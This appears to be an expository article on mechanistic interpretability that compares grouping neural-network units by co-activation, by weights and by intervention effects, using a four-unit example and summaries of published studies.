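# When correlational and interventional decompositions of a neural network disagree

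## Three criteria for dividing a network into modules

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines what the layers do by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. The people who ran the procedure usually cannot explain how the finished network gets its results. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out, and it mostly starts by dividing the network into parts and asking what each part does.

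*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by more than two dozen researchers, concludes that the obvious pieces of a neural network make poor units of explanation and that the field has no settled way of finding better ones. Researchers therefore have to choose a criterion for grouping a network's parts. They may group parts that are active at the same time, parts with strong connections between them, or parts that change the output in the same way when altered. Grouping by joint activity is correlational, grouping by the effects of alterations is interventional, and the two methods can divide the same layer of the same trained network differently.

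### Units, weights and activations

A layer is made up of neurons. For each input to the network, a neuron produces one number, its activation. It multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and usually a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU neuron that receives two activations, x1 and x2, computes h = max(0, w1x1 + w2x2 + b), where w1 and w2 are the weights and b is the constant.

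A network's weights stay fixed after training, while its activations change with the input. Anyone with a copy of the network can therefore read its weights without running it, but a statement about its activations depends on the inputs used.

One can also group channels or learned features instead of neurons. In image networks, the elements are often channels, which are sets of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the image. In language models, researchers often use learned features because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a fixed pattern of activation across the layer's neurons and counts as one feature.

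Rewriting a network's activations as SAE features loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that used a dictionary of 16 million features to rewrite activations in OpenAI's GPT-4. With the rewritten activations, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Grouping SAE features therefore divides an approximation of the network, and sometimes a rough one.

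A unit is a neuron, a channel or a learned feature, and a module is a set of units grouped by some stated criterion. This definition is deliberately minimal. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) treat a module as a cluster of units that function similarly, though they do not intend this to settle what a module is. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as functioning similarly.

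### What each criterion uses as evidence

A co-activation grouping puts together units whose activations vary together across a dataset. In one of their methods, Lange and colleagues measure this with the absolute value of the covariance. For each input, they multiply the two units' deviations from their own averages, then average these products over the dataset and ignore the sign of the result. They call this an upstream measure because it compares how two units respond to inputs. The calculation does not use anything that happens later in the network. The grouping may change if the dataset changes, even when the network stays the same.

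A weight grouping uses only the network's weights. It treats the network as a graph and looks for sets of units with dense or strong connections to each other and few or weak connections to other units. This requires no dataset, but one must still make other choices, for example whether to count incoming weights, outgoing weights or both. The weights can also often be rescaled without changing what the network computes.

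An effect grouping uses the results of interventions. One alters a unit while the network is running, records how the output changes, and puts together the units whose alteration changes the output in the same way. Likeness of this kind is downstream similarity. There are two common ways to alter a unit:

- Ablation removes a unit, a direction or a weight, by setting it to zero or to an uninformative value such as its average.
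- Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input.

Sharkey and colleagues illustrate patching with two prompts, "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". An experimenter runs the model on the France prompt but copies in an activation from the Italy run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that activation affects which capital the model names. Sharkey and colleagues also mention that the test cannot detect information that is the same in both runs, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

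The result of an ablation can depend on the value that replaces a neuron's activation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose twelve neurons in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, because ablating them had a large effect on two-option questions about capital cities. Setting all twelve to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing twelve random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the chosen neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions also barely changed the margin. These activations are nearly constant across questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 and a typical size of 2.53, so zeroing removed a signal that the answer depends on, while swapping replaced it with a near copy. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the answer depends on these neurons, but not that they hold the facts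 about Paris.

Neuroscientists have a stricter standard for interventions, the double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another part does the reverse. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, point out that researchers usually use a proxy instead, selectivity, meaning that a unit responds more to one function than to another. They trained recurrent networks, which process their input step by step and feed their own activations back in, on eleven cognitive tasks, then tested both criteria on them. Two tasks, responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger, share no computational requirements.

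In networks with a ReLU-like activation function, 74% of neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, and ablating the specialised groups produced a double dissociation score of 0.59. In networks with tanh, a function that levels off at both ends, only 30% were specialised and the score was 0.00. Saha and colleagues then rotated the axes of the tanh networks' activations and ablated sets of directions instead of sets of neurons. The score rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 when they allowed any well-behaved linear change of axes. They found these directions by optimising for the two tasks, so the method can only separate functions specified in advance. But they ran the ablations on held-out data, and the results show that a network can have modules made of directions even when its neurons don't divide into modules.

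Two units can have similar activity but different effects, or the reverse, because activity and effect are different parts of what a unit does. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) describes a component's action as a composition of its receptive field (its sensitivity to the input) and its projective field (its effect on the output). Lange and colleagues found little agreement between upstream and downstream clusters computed for the same layers.

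### The matching distinction in neuroscience

Neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity, which Laasch, Braun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity*. Structural connectivity consists of the physical connections between neurons or regions. Functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between their activities, usually measured as correlation. Effective connectivity is the causal influence of one neuron's or region's activity on another's. The distinction matters because the activities of two unconnected neurons can be strongly correlated when a third neuron drives both.

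These correspond only roughly to weights, co-activation and effects. Effective connectivity is the influence of one neuron on another, whereas an effect grouping is based on effects on the whole network's output. Researchers also infer effective connectivity mostly by fitting a model to recordings, and only some methods perturb the brain. Usage varies too. *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans* (2022) uses "functional connectivity" for effects measured by stimulating neurons, which are "effective" connectivity by the definitions above.

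The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a nearly complete wiring diagram, which allows a direct comparison. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) used the same method to divide 188 head neurons twice, once by wiring and once by how signals spread after stimulation. They found 20 modules in the wiring and 6 in the signals. The agreement between the two divisions was 0.105, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means the divisions are identical. It fell further when they forced both divisions to have the same number of modules. One module was nearly the same in both divisions. It consists of the neurons of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which have only two synaptic connections to the rest of the network.

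Some of that disagreement has no counterpart in an artificial network. Neurons in the worm also signal through chemicals that diffuse between cells and don't appear in any wiring diagram, whereas an artificial network's weights, constants and activation functions fix every effect inside it. But *Tractography-based priors for dynamic causal models* points out that anatomy in the brain constrains effective connectivity without determining it, and this also applies to artificial networks. Even for the worm, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, find no consensus on whether structural modules correspond to functional units.

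### A four-unit example

The criteria can disagree even with no noise, no missing wires and no accident of training to blame. Here is an invented network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are independent of each other, and each equals 1 or 2 with equal probability. Four ReLU units read the inputs, and two outputs add up the units:

- h1 = h2 = x1
- h3 = h4 = x2
- y1 = h1 + h3
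- y2 = h2 + h4

Every connection has weight 1. The inputs are always positive, so the ReLU never changes anything.

The first criterion groups units by how correlated their activity is. The units h1 and h2 always have the same value, so their correlation is 1, and the same is true of h3 and h4. Because the inputs are independent, the correlation between h1 and either h3 or h4 is 0. Co-activation therefore unambiguously divides the units into {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}.

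Setting h1 alone to zero reduces the output y1 from x1 + x2 to x2, and setting h3 alone to zero reduces it to x1. In both cases, y1 drops by 1.5 on average and y2 does not change.

| Unit | Activation | Average change in y1 when zeroed | Average change in y2 when zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | x1 | −1.5 | 0 |
| h2 | x1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| h3 | x2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| h4 | x2 | 0 | −1.5 |

The effect grouping is {h1, h3} and {h2, h4}, which is just as clean and splits each co-activation module in half. Patching gives the same grouping. On the input (1, 1), the outputs are (2, 2). Copying in the value of h1 from a run on (2, 1) changes the outputs to (3, 2), as does copying in the value of h3 from a run on (1, 2). The same operation on h2 or h4 gives (2, 3). Ablating each unit to its average of 1.5 also gives this grouping if one compares the sizes of the output changes and ignores their signs, because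 the output rises by 0.5 on half the inputs and falls by 0.5 on the other half, so the signed changes cancel.

The weights don't favor either grouping. Each of the four units has one incoming and one outgoing connection, and h1 shares its input with h2 and its output with h3. The full network is a ring of eight nodes: x1, h1, y1, h3, x2, h4, y2, h2, and back to x1. Splitting the ring into two halves of four means cutting two connections of weight 1, whether the split keeps h1 with h2 or with h3. An analyst would get the co-activation grouping by comparing only incoming weights and the effect grouping by comparing only outgoing weights, but nothing in the network determines which comparison to use.

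No amount of recorded activations and outputs from the intact network would show that h1 feeds y1 and h2 feeds y2. Both outputs always equal x1 + x2, so outputs like (3, 2) never occur. Correlating the units with the outputs does not help either, because every unit has the same correlation, about 0.71, with both. The weights determine which unit feeds which output, and interventions can reveal this.

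The criteria can also agree. If the outputs are rewired so that y1 = h1 + h2 and y2 = h3 + h4, activity, weights and ablation all give the modules {h1, h2} and {h3, h4}. A weaker form of agreement appears in real networks. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) studies models of single-cell biology and compares the downstream features that change under intervention with those that co-activation statistics identify. The two sets of features overlap by 91–95%, but this doesn't show which features belong together in a module. The two analyses also started from entirely different source features, so a group of features that respond to nearly everything could produce a similar overlap.

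### What "this module does X" can mean

After grouping units into modules, people usually go on to describe the modules with sentences such as "this module carries x1" or "this module produces y1". In the four-unit network, the first sentence is true of {h1, h2} and the second is true of {h1, h3}. If the groupings are swapped, both sentences are false. An engineer who confused the two and zeroed {h1, h2} to switch off y1 would get y1 = y2 = x2, which damages both outputs without switching off either. Zeroing {h1, h3} sets y1 to 0 and leaves y2 unchanged.

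The modules that ablation identifies depend on which functions the researcher chooses to study, so ablation alone does not show which modules are real. It supports {h1, h3} as a module only if the chosen functions are the two outputs. Zeroing {h1, h2} removes all dependence on x1 and preserves all dependence on x2, and zeroing {h3, h4} does the reverse, so there is also a double dissociation between using x1 and using x2.

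Interventions can also mislead about what a part is for. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated MOS 6502, an early home computer chip that engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing 1,565 of them made no difference, and removing 1,560 stopped every game. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game, so by the usual reasoning there might be a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a given game happens to need some of them. The measurements were exact, but the fact that a game will not start without a transistor does not show that the transistor is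 there for that game.

Many people would most like to be able to say of part of an AI system that "this component implements the model's goal". If that were true, they could hope to inspect the component to learn what the model is pursuing, or edit it to change the pursuit. Even a more modest claim of this kind has been hard to establish in neuroscience. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) note that parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, and that researchers still debate whether those areas are causally important for deception. Claims about goals are even easier to get wrong. A set of units might be active whenever a model works towards some end because those units select its actions, or only because they recognise the situations in which that end comes up. Ablating either kind could change the model's behaviour. What evidence would show that a component implements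 the goal, and which of the three groupings, if any, can supply it?

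## Grouping units that are active together

Co-activation grouping is the easiest of the three criteria to apply. It requires a trained network, a dataset and enough storage for the activations, but no changes to the network or tracing of its connections. Researchers have used it to find what look like modules for countries, languages and general competence in language models. Further tests are needed after the clustering to determine whether the groups deserve these names.

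### From recordings to clusters

An analyst runs the network on N inputs and records the activation a_i(x) of each unit i on each input x. In symbols, the covariance of units i and j is:

cov(i, j) = (1/N) Σ (a_i(x) − m_i)(a_j(x) − m_j)

The sum runs over the inputs, and m_i is the average activation of unit i. Covariance depends on how large the activations happen to be. In a ReLU network, one can double a unit's incoming weights and constant and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output, yet all its covariances with other units double. Dividing by the two standard deviations, s_i and s_j, removes the problem and gives the correlation:

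corr(i, j) = cov(i, j) / (s_i s_j)

SAE features are zero on most inputs, so researchers often ignore the size of the activations and count how often two features fire together. Raw counts are misleading because a feature that fires on nearly every input co-occurs with almost every other feature. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, tried five ways of correcting for this. Three of them are easy to compare on an invented example with two features and 100 passages of text. Both features fire in n11 passages, only the first in n10, only the second in n01, and neither in n00. The first feature fires in r1 passages in total and the second in r2.

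- Simple matching = (n11 + n00) / 100
- Jaccard similarity = n11 / (n11 + n10 + n01)
- Phi coefficient = (n11·n00 − n10·n01) / √(r1(100 − r1)·r2(100 − r2))

| Pair of features | Passages with both | Simple matching | Jaccard | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each fires in 90 passages, independently | 81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Each fires in 5, always together | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each fires in 5, never together | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.05 |

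Simple matching counts inputs where both features are off as agreement, so it gives 0.90 to two features that never fire together. Jaccard gives 0.82 to two unrelated features that both fire often. Phi, the correlation between two on/off variables, scores all three pairs correctly.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead divides the co-occurrence counts by how often the features fire and drops the weak links. It also describes a pattern in which a general "parent" feature fires alongside each of several specific "children" that rarely fire alongside each other. A clustering algorithm that requires every member of a module to resemble every other member would split up this group.

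The last step is clustering. Li and colleagues used spectral clustering, which treats the similarities between units as the strengths of links in a graph. It uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph to place strongly linked units near each other, then divides the units into k clusters. The analyst picks k, and the algorithm returns k clusters even if the network has no modules.

Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from The Pile, a large mixed text dataset, through Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. They counted two SAE features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens (words or word pieces). When they grouped the features into two clusters, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English. With three clusters, the English cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for long scientific papers.

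These clusters closely resemble a list of the kinds of text in The Pile. On a dataset of only novels, the code features would hardly fire, so the first split could not appear. Block size also matters, because two features must respond to the same word to co-occur on a single token, but they only need to respond to the same sort of text to co-occur in a block of 256 tokens. Li and colleagues found that features in the same cluster tend to point in similar directions in activation space, far more than expected by chance. But the SAE learned those directions from activations on text, so the match is weak evidence of how the model uses the features.

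Even the list of units to be clustered depends partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. In one case, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features across runs.

### Modules for countries, languages and verbs

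Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, grouped co-active SAE features and then intervened on the groups. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with, for example, three sentences naming the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by an unfinished sentence about China. At each layer they kept every feature that ranked among the five most active on some token. They linked two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9. Then they discarded features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a candidate module.

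A prompt like this has only a few dozen tokens. If two features fire on the word "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, regardless of how each affects the output. The procedure therefore tends to group features that respond to the same words.

Before Deng and colleagues ablated the country module for China, the model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Afterwards its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw, Rome, Paris and Berlin, so it still produced capitals, but of the wrong countries. To steer the model, they then set the China module to zero, raised the features of the Nigeria module, and asked for the capital of China in a new wording. They counted "Abuja" as a success. They also swapped relations, such as "capital" for "language", and swapped the country and the relation together. The tasks covered three facts about ten countries, translations of eleven words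 into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs.

| Task | Concept swapped | Relation swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb forms | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The average for verb relations combines very different results. Steering towards a word's first letter worked 81% of the time, while steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked.

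The effects of the country modules are too specific to be explained by general damage to the model. Boosting an arbitrary set of active features would not make a model answer "Abuja", so the features in the Nigeria module influence which country the answer is about. Ablating country modules also left accuracy on questions about other countries at 100%, which comes close to a double dissociation between one country and another. The verb modules were much less specific, and ablating them cut accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

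It is less clear how much co-activation contributed to these results. The procedure yields many candidate modules per prompt, and Deng and colleagues chose among them by hand. For country facts, they ablated the candidates and kept those that changed the answer in the expected way. For the other tasks, they merged several influential candidates. The final modules are therefore grouped partly by their effects. Deng and colleagues also chose the steering strength that gave the highest success rate on the same questions. For country swaps, the rate was 96% at a strength of 0.1 but 22% at 0.25.

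Steering with only the single most influential feature succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both, so the full modules do better than one feature. But this might simply be because they contain more features. The main text has no comparison with equally large sets of equally active features chosen another way, such as any features that fire on the word "Nigeria", whether or not they correlate across layers. The experiments therefore show that these sets of features have the effects claimed, but not that co-activation is the reason.

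A module's label can be wrong even when intervening on the module changes the model's answer. When Deng and colleagues steered the model from "break" and "hide" towards the past tense of "sink", it produced "sought" and "slid". They suggest that the "sink" module may instead represent words beginning with s.

### "Functional networks" borrowed from brain imaging

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, treated the outputs of a language model's feed-forward blocks, the parts that process each token separately, like brain scans and applied independent component analysis (ICA) to them. Neuroscientists use ICA on functional magnetic resonance imaging recordings, which track blood oxygen across the brain, to separate them into a few underlying signals, each with a map of the regions that carry it.

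ICA assumes that the recordings X are mixtures of independent sources S, so that X = AS. It first rescales the data to remove all linear correlations and give every direction a variance of 1, then searches for the rotation that makes the sources as independent as possible. The mixing matrix A records how strongly each neuron carries each source. A "functional network" is the set of neurons whose entries in A for one source exceed a threshold, and a neuron can belong to several networks.

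To see whether the networks recur, Liu and colleagues derived ten templates from pooled samples of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code. They then analysed new samples one at a time and counted a match if the neurons shared by a network and a template made up more than 20% of the neurons in either. In Qwen2.5-3B, one template had 64 matches in code and none in the other three kinds of text, while another had between 55 and 73 in every kind. In the larger ChatGLM3-6B, the ten templates had 19 matches in total. Liu and colleagues suspect that bigger models divide their functions more finely, so that ten components are too few. The low count could also mean that the larger model has no stable networks of this sort.

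They then masked the networks. GPT-2, fine-tuned to sort news stories into four categories, was normally 86% accurate. Masking all ten networks, which contain less than 2% of the neurons, cut this to 56%, whereas masking a random 15% of neurons left it at 85%. In Qwen, masking ten networks reduced the score on five of seven tasks to zero. Guessing would score above zero on two-option questions, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Liu and colleagues report that it could no longer produce coherent text. These results show that the model needs these neurons to work, but not that each network has a function of its own.

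The random control does not rule out that any highly active neurons would give the same result. Liu and colleagues' formulas imply that the squares of a neuron's entries in A, summed over a full set of sources, equal the variance of its activity. A threshold on A therefore tends to select neurons whose activity varies a lot, while a random sample will mostly contain ones that vary less. A fairer test would mask neurons that vary as much but that ICA left out of the networks.

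Masking one 15-neuron network in GPT-2 on its own lowered accuracy to 68%, but masking another of the same size left it at 85%. Masking a third network, with 72 neurons, also had little effect. So being active together did not make a group of neurons important, and one or two very influential neurons could explain why some networks were.

Comparing a group of units with a random group of the same size can change the conclusion about what the group does. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) used pruning instead of co-activation to group weight matrices by the skills they seemed to serve. Fine-tuning the group associated with a skill gave no clear gain in accuracy over fine-tuning a random group of the same size.

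### Correlation through a common cause

In the four-unit network, h1 and h2 have a correlation of 1 because both copy x1, yet they feed different outputs. Statisticians call a common cause like x1 a confounder. In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) argue that neuroscientists have been overlooking confounders on an enormous scale. Mehler and Kording say that one neuron influences another if perturbing the first would change the second. Most estimates of "connectivity" come from recordings alone, and an unrecorded neuron could have caused any correlation they contain.

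A confounder can even reverse the sign of a correlation. Suppose neuron A excites neuron B, so that each extra unit of activity in A adds one unit to B. In one brain state, the activities of A and B are (9, 1), (10, 2) and (11, 3). In another, they are (1, 9), (2, 10) and (3, 11). The correlation is 1 within each state but −0.92 across all six recordings, as if A inhibited B. Mehler and Kording use this pattern, known as Simpson's paradox, to show that the sign of a correlation is no guide to causation.

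Looking at which neuron fires first does not solve the problem. Mehler and Kording write the activity of all neurons at time t as x_t = A x_{t−1} + noise, where the matrix A holds the true influences (it has nothing to do with the A of ICA). The experimenter sees only a few combinations of neurons, y_t = M x_t. The correlation between the measured signals at successive moments, leaving out normalisation, is then

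R = M A V Mᵗ

where V is the covariance of all the neurons and Mᵗ is M with its rows and columns swapped. The influences the experimenter wants are in A, but V comes mixed in with them, and V depends on everything that was not recorded. For a small case, let an unseen neuron C drive both P and Q one step later, and let C's activity at one moment have a correlation of 0.9 with its activity at the next. Then P's activity has a correlation of 0.9 with Q's activity one step later, and Q's with P's. It looks like a strong influence in both directions, and there is none.

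With N neurons and K measured signals, the influence matrices that fit the same R form a family with N² − K² dimensions. When N is in the billions and K is in the hundreds, the measurements rule out very little. Mehler and Kording cite a simulation in which leaving out 20% of the neurons cut the accuracy of the reconstructed connections from 100% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Artificial networks are much better suited to these algorithms, because one can record every unit. Mehler and Kording accept that many of the algorithms make sense for exhaustively recorded systems, though inference remains hard there. Complete recordings eliminate hidden causes, but they still don't let one separate the effects of two units that always have the same value, such as h1 and h2.

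Mehler and Kording think part of the problem is vocabulary, because words such as "connectivity" and "flow" suggest mechanisms to anyone who has not seen the formulas. Their examples of this misleading wording include a 2008 paper of Kording's. The term "functional network" has the same drawback. In brain imaging it means regions that are active together, but it sounds like a network with a function. Mehler and Kording do not object to studying joint activity, which can reveal regularities and supply markers of disease, but they want neuroscientists to stop calling the results causal.

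### Structure in the data that looks like structure in the model

Units in a language model are often active together because they respond to the same text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of trained language models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomised models' activations. They had a language model describe each feature and scored the feature by how well its description predicted which tokens activated it. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, features from the randomised versions scored about as well as features from the trained one. Scores fell to near chance only when each token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

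In the trained model, however, features in deeper layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models stayed tied to one or a few. The gap in scores was also larger in small models. Still, features for a curly bracket and the word "return" would co-occur in code even if the network had learned nothing, so the code cluster that Li and colleagues found might turn up in an untrained copy of Gemma. They compared their clusters with shuffled labels and random feature directions, neither of which tests this.

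A more general objection applies to every method that analyzes only one layer's activations. Such methods find features of the activations, which are patterns that compactly describe which activations occur, but explaining the model requires the features that its later layers use. Rewiring the outputs of the four-unit network changed its effect grouping but left every activation unchanged, so any method that uses only activations must give the same answer for both versions.

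Activations can contain a pattern that the model never uses. If a network receives two numbers, x and y, that always lie on some complicated curve in the dataset, the curve will appear in the activations even if the network processes the numbers as if they were unrelated. Defenders of activation methods reply that one can ablate or steer a suspected feature and check whether the output changes as expected, as Deng and colleagues did. This test catches patterns with no effect, but a direction that is merely close to one the model uses would also pass, and it is often unclear how the output should change. Training on two layers at once does not necessarily help either, because a layer that only rotates the plane preserves the curve.

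A decomposition can also have the wrong resolution. An SAE might describe a curve in activation space with 500 features, each covering a short stretch, while later layers read only 100 directions, spaced closely where precision matters and widely elsewhere. We can't tell where precision matters from the curve alone.

The same applies to combinations of features. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. SAE training favours descriptions with few active features, so the SAE will tend to learn "red square", "blue circle" and so on, with one feature active at a time instead of two. An analyst could spot the two-by-two pattern without looking at later layers, but that would not show that the model uses it. Sparsity can also favour separate features. If three features are active at once in each of two independent sets, describing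 the pairs takes 3 × 3 = 9 active features, while describing the sets separately takes 3 + 3 = 6. In both cases the SAE's description depends on the number of active features, and the model might compute with the other description.

Computation also produces activity that has no effect on the output. For example, if ten ReLU neurons receive a number x and the output is a weighted sum of their activations that approximates x², the output depends on only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space. The nine directions at right angles to it have no effect. The activations alone don't show which direction matters, but the gradient of the output with respect to them does, because the gradient of a weighted sum is its list of weights. This is a good practical solution, and some later methods cluster neurons by co-occurring attributions for this reason, but it relies on information about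 what happens downstream as well as the activations.

People still disagree about how much this matters. A human can learn from a "red square" feature that the model represents red things and squares, even if the model keeps colour and shape apart, and many people would be happy to know that much. Others reply that the original neurons also contain all the information, only divided up unhelpfully, and that the purpose was to find the right division. These are toy examples, so they cannot show how often real decompositions go wrong. Some data is also still necessary. The weights of a classifier may show exactly how it separates A from B, but somebody needs data to find out what A and B are before judging whether the classifier is safe.

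## Grouping units by their weights

Grouping units by their weights can distinguish the two versions of the four-unit network that have identical activations, because their outgoing connections differ. Grouping by co-activation can't do this. However, the usual weight-based methods rely on the size of the weights, and a large weight may have no effect on the output while a small one has a big effect.

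### From a network to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a trained network as a graph. Every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Two neurons in neighbouring layers share an edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. In convolutional networks, the nodes are channels, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute weights in the filter that maps one channel to the other. The graph leaves out the bias terms and ignores whether a weight is positive or negative.

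The aim is to divide the graph into k clusters so that little strength crosses between them. Simply minimising the crossing strength would tend to split off single neurons with weak connections, so the normalised cut, or n-cut, compares what leaves each cluster with the cluster's total:

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

The sum runs over the clusters. W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster X_i, and vol(X_i) adds up the strengths of all edges at each of its neurons, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. Suppose we pick a cluster at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength. The n-cut divided by k is the probability that this edge leads out of the cluster.

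No known algorithm finds the lowest n-cut quickly for large graphs. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem. Let A be the matrix of edge strengths, and let D be a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total strength. If one gives every neuron i a number u_i, then

uᵗ(D − A)u = Σ A_ij (u_i − u_j)²

where the sum runs over the edges. The result is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. An exact clustering would allow only a few values for these numbers, one per cluster, which is what makes the search hard. Spectral clustering allows any values, and the best ones are then the eigenvectors of (D − A)u = λDu with the smallest λ. The first k eigenvectors give each neuron k coordinates, and a standard algorithm called k-means groups neurons with nearby coordinates.

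Spectral clustering returns k clusters for any graph, and a low n-cut could come merely from a few big weights and many tiny ones. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer, and clustered every copy. They called a network relatively clusterable if its n-cut was low compared with those of its copies.

### Clusters in image classifiers

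Most of the networks were small image classifiers, and the units in each were divided into 12 clusters. Some networks were pruned, which removed 90% of their weights during extra training. Some were trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or with an L1 penalty on the total size of the weights.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
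|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, photos, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

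Each of the six large classifiers taken from other researchers had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, though the margin could be small. ResNet-50's n-cut was 4.13, compared with 4.19 for its shuffled copies.

These clusters are still heavily connected to one another. In the fully connected networks with dropout and pruning, an n-cut of 8.35 over 12 clusters means that about 70% of the connection strength at a typical cluster's neurons leads out of the cluster, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. "Clusterable" here means that this share is somewhat lower than expected by chance.

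Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters arise when parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they trained networks to output the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side, which requires recognising each separately. After pruning, all five of these networks were more clustered than all their shuffled copies, compared with three of five when both digits were always the same. That fits the hypothesis, but they also had networks memorise 3,000 images of random noise with random labels. Without dropout, all ten of these networks were more clustered than all their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. Random noise has no meaningful sub-tasks, so clusters in the weights are poor evidence of functions anyone could name. That needs a separate test, such as ablating the clusters, which Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021)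 did in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*.

### The same function with different weights

Rescaling a ReLU neuron changes its covariances and the n-cut, but not the network's outputs. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) defines rescaling as multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by any positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ.

In the four-unit network, the grouping by input puts h1 with h2, and the grouping by output puts h1 with h3. To divide all eight nodes, let the grouping by input be {x1, h1, h2, y2} and {x2, h3, h4, y1}, and let the grouping by output be {y1, h1, h3, x1} and {y2, h2, h4, x2}. If every incoming weight is a and every outgoing weight is b, the n-cut is b/(a + b) for the grouping by input and a/(a + b) for the grouping by output. The network computes y1 = y2 = x1 + x2 whenever ab = 1.

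| Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | n-cut of grouping by input | n-cut of grouping by output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

When the two groupings are tied, multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing weights by 10 makes the evidence for the co-activation grouping look overwhelming. The opposite rescaling does the same for the effect grouping. Yet these networks all produce the same output for every input.

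An obvious remedy is to fix the scale before clustering. Filan and colleagues ran into the problem when they added a training penalty for weights that cluster poorly. They point out that rescaling neurons can lower this penalty without making the network more modular "in any real sense". After each training step, they therefore rescaled every hidden neuron so that the vector of its incoming weights and constant had length √2. This prevents rescaling from lowering the penalty and guarantees that two rescaled copies of a network get the same clusters.

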